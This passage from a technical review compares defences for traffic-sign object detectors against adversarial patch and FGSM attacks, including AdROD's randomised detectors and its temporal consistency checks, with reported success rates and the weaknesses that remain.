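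A simpler procedure, which Chen and colleagues also call adversarial training, retrains the detector on a fixed set of attacked images. Retraining on RP2 images lowered YOLOv8's mAP50 under FGSM from 72.65% to 40.78%. Retraining on images with random noise instead raised it to 89.27%, slightly higher than the 88.63% reached with a mixture of four attacks. Chen and colleagues appear to have generated the attacked test images using the original detector, so these scores may be a poor guide to how well the retrained detectors would resist an attacker who has the new weights.

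### New detectors for every image

If an attacker needs the detector's weights, changing them constantly should make the attack harder. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, do this with a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. From random numbers, it generates small changes to the weights $\Theta$ of a ready-trained YOLO detector:

$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA.$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow, which keeps the hypernetwork small. A 256 × 256 layer has 65,536 weights, but with the chosen width of 4, the two matrices have only 2,048 entries in total.

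The same random numbers also shuffle the pixels within every 4 × 4 block of the image, and each new detector is trained only on clean images shuffled in its own way. On photographs of stop signs with a digitally added patch, the attack worked 72.8% of the time without a defence. Varying the weights alone reduced this to 61.3%, shuffling alone to 49.8%, and both together to 19.5%.

In its continuous mode, AdROD runs ten generated detectors on every image as well as the original one. It keeps confident detections and some weak ones if the ten detectors disagree strongly about objectness, because a patch rarely fools all of them equally. This mode lowers mAP on clean images by about 2 points and reduces the speed on an embedded computer from 66.9 to 5.4 images per second.

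Wu, Guo and colleagues then tested attackers who knew the whole system except the random numbers. These attackers generated their own detectors and computed one patch against all of them and the original detector. The attack success rate rose only from 19.5% to 25.7%.

That test is encouraging, but a better attack may exist. The strongest patch came from an attacker who generated two detectors. When the attacker generated ten, which should represent the defence better, success fell to 15.3%. Wu, Guo and colleagues explain that fooling more detectors with one patch is harder. But the patch computed with ten detectors also fooled the original detector only 22.2% of the time, and AdROD keeps what the original detector finds. An attacker who gave the original detector more weight might therefore do better.

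AdROD also addresses a different threat from FGSM on a camera feed. Its developers assume that the attacker can't alter the digital image, and they exclude attacks that create false objects. The continuous mode keeps any box from the original detector that no other box overlaps, so it would pass on many of the false signs that an iterative attack produces. To remove them, the system would need the opposite rule, such as accepting a sign only if several detectors find it, but that would make real signs easier to hide.

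### Checking consistency over time

AdROD's on-demand mode avoids most of the extra computation by generating new detectors only when an object vanishes suddenly. A real sign normally leaves the image gradually, at the edge or behind another object. Until then, the system runs only the original detector and a tracker that predicts where each object should appear next. If an object vanishes suddenly and stays missing for three images, the system generates detectors one at a time until one finds the object again.

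The on-demand mode processes 68.7 images per second on the same embedded computer when there is no attack, and averages 13.9 under attack. In an outdoor test, a printed patch on a stop sign hid the sign from the undefended detector in every image taken between 8 and 4 metres away. Over the whole approach, the attack succeeded in 5.8% of images with the on-demand mode and 2.5% with the continuous mode. The defence was less effective in a separate test with a different camera on a car moving at 20 km/h. There, a patch that worked in 75.9% of images without a defence still worked in 34.5% with the on-demand mode and 31.0% with the continuous mode.

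In a simulator, cars using either mode missed no stop signs at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, cars using the on-demand mode occasionally missed one because the sign appeared in too few images before the car had to brake. The check also fails if the attack hides the sign from the start, because the tracker must have detected the sign at least once. The adaptive attacks targeted only the continuous mode, so nobody has shown how well the on-demand mode works against an attacker who exploits this gap.

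A similar check could look for signs that don't grow as they should when the car approaches, although none of these studies tests it. If the car is travelling at 120 km/h, a sign that is 20 pixels wide at 60 metres should be about 45 pixels wide one second later, at 27 metres. A box that stays at 20 pixels can't be a roadside sign. This would catch false boxes that stay fixed or jump around from image to image. An attacker who controls the camera feed and knows about the check could make the false sign grow at the right rate, but would need to know the car's speed.
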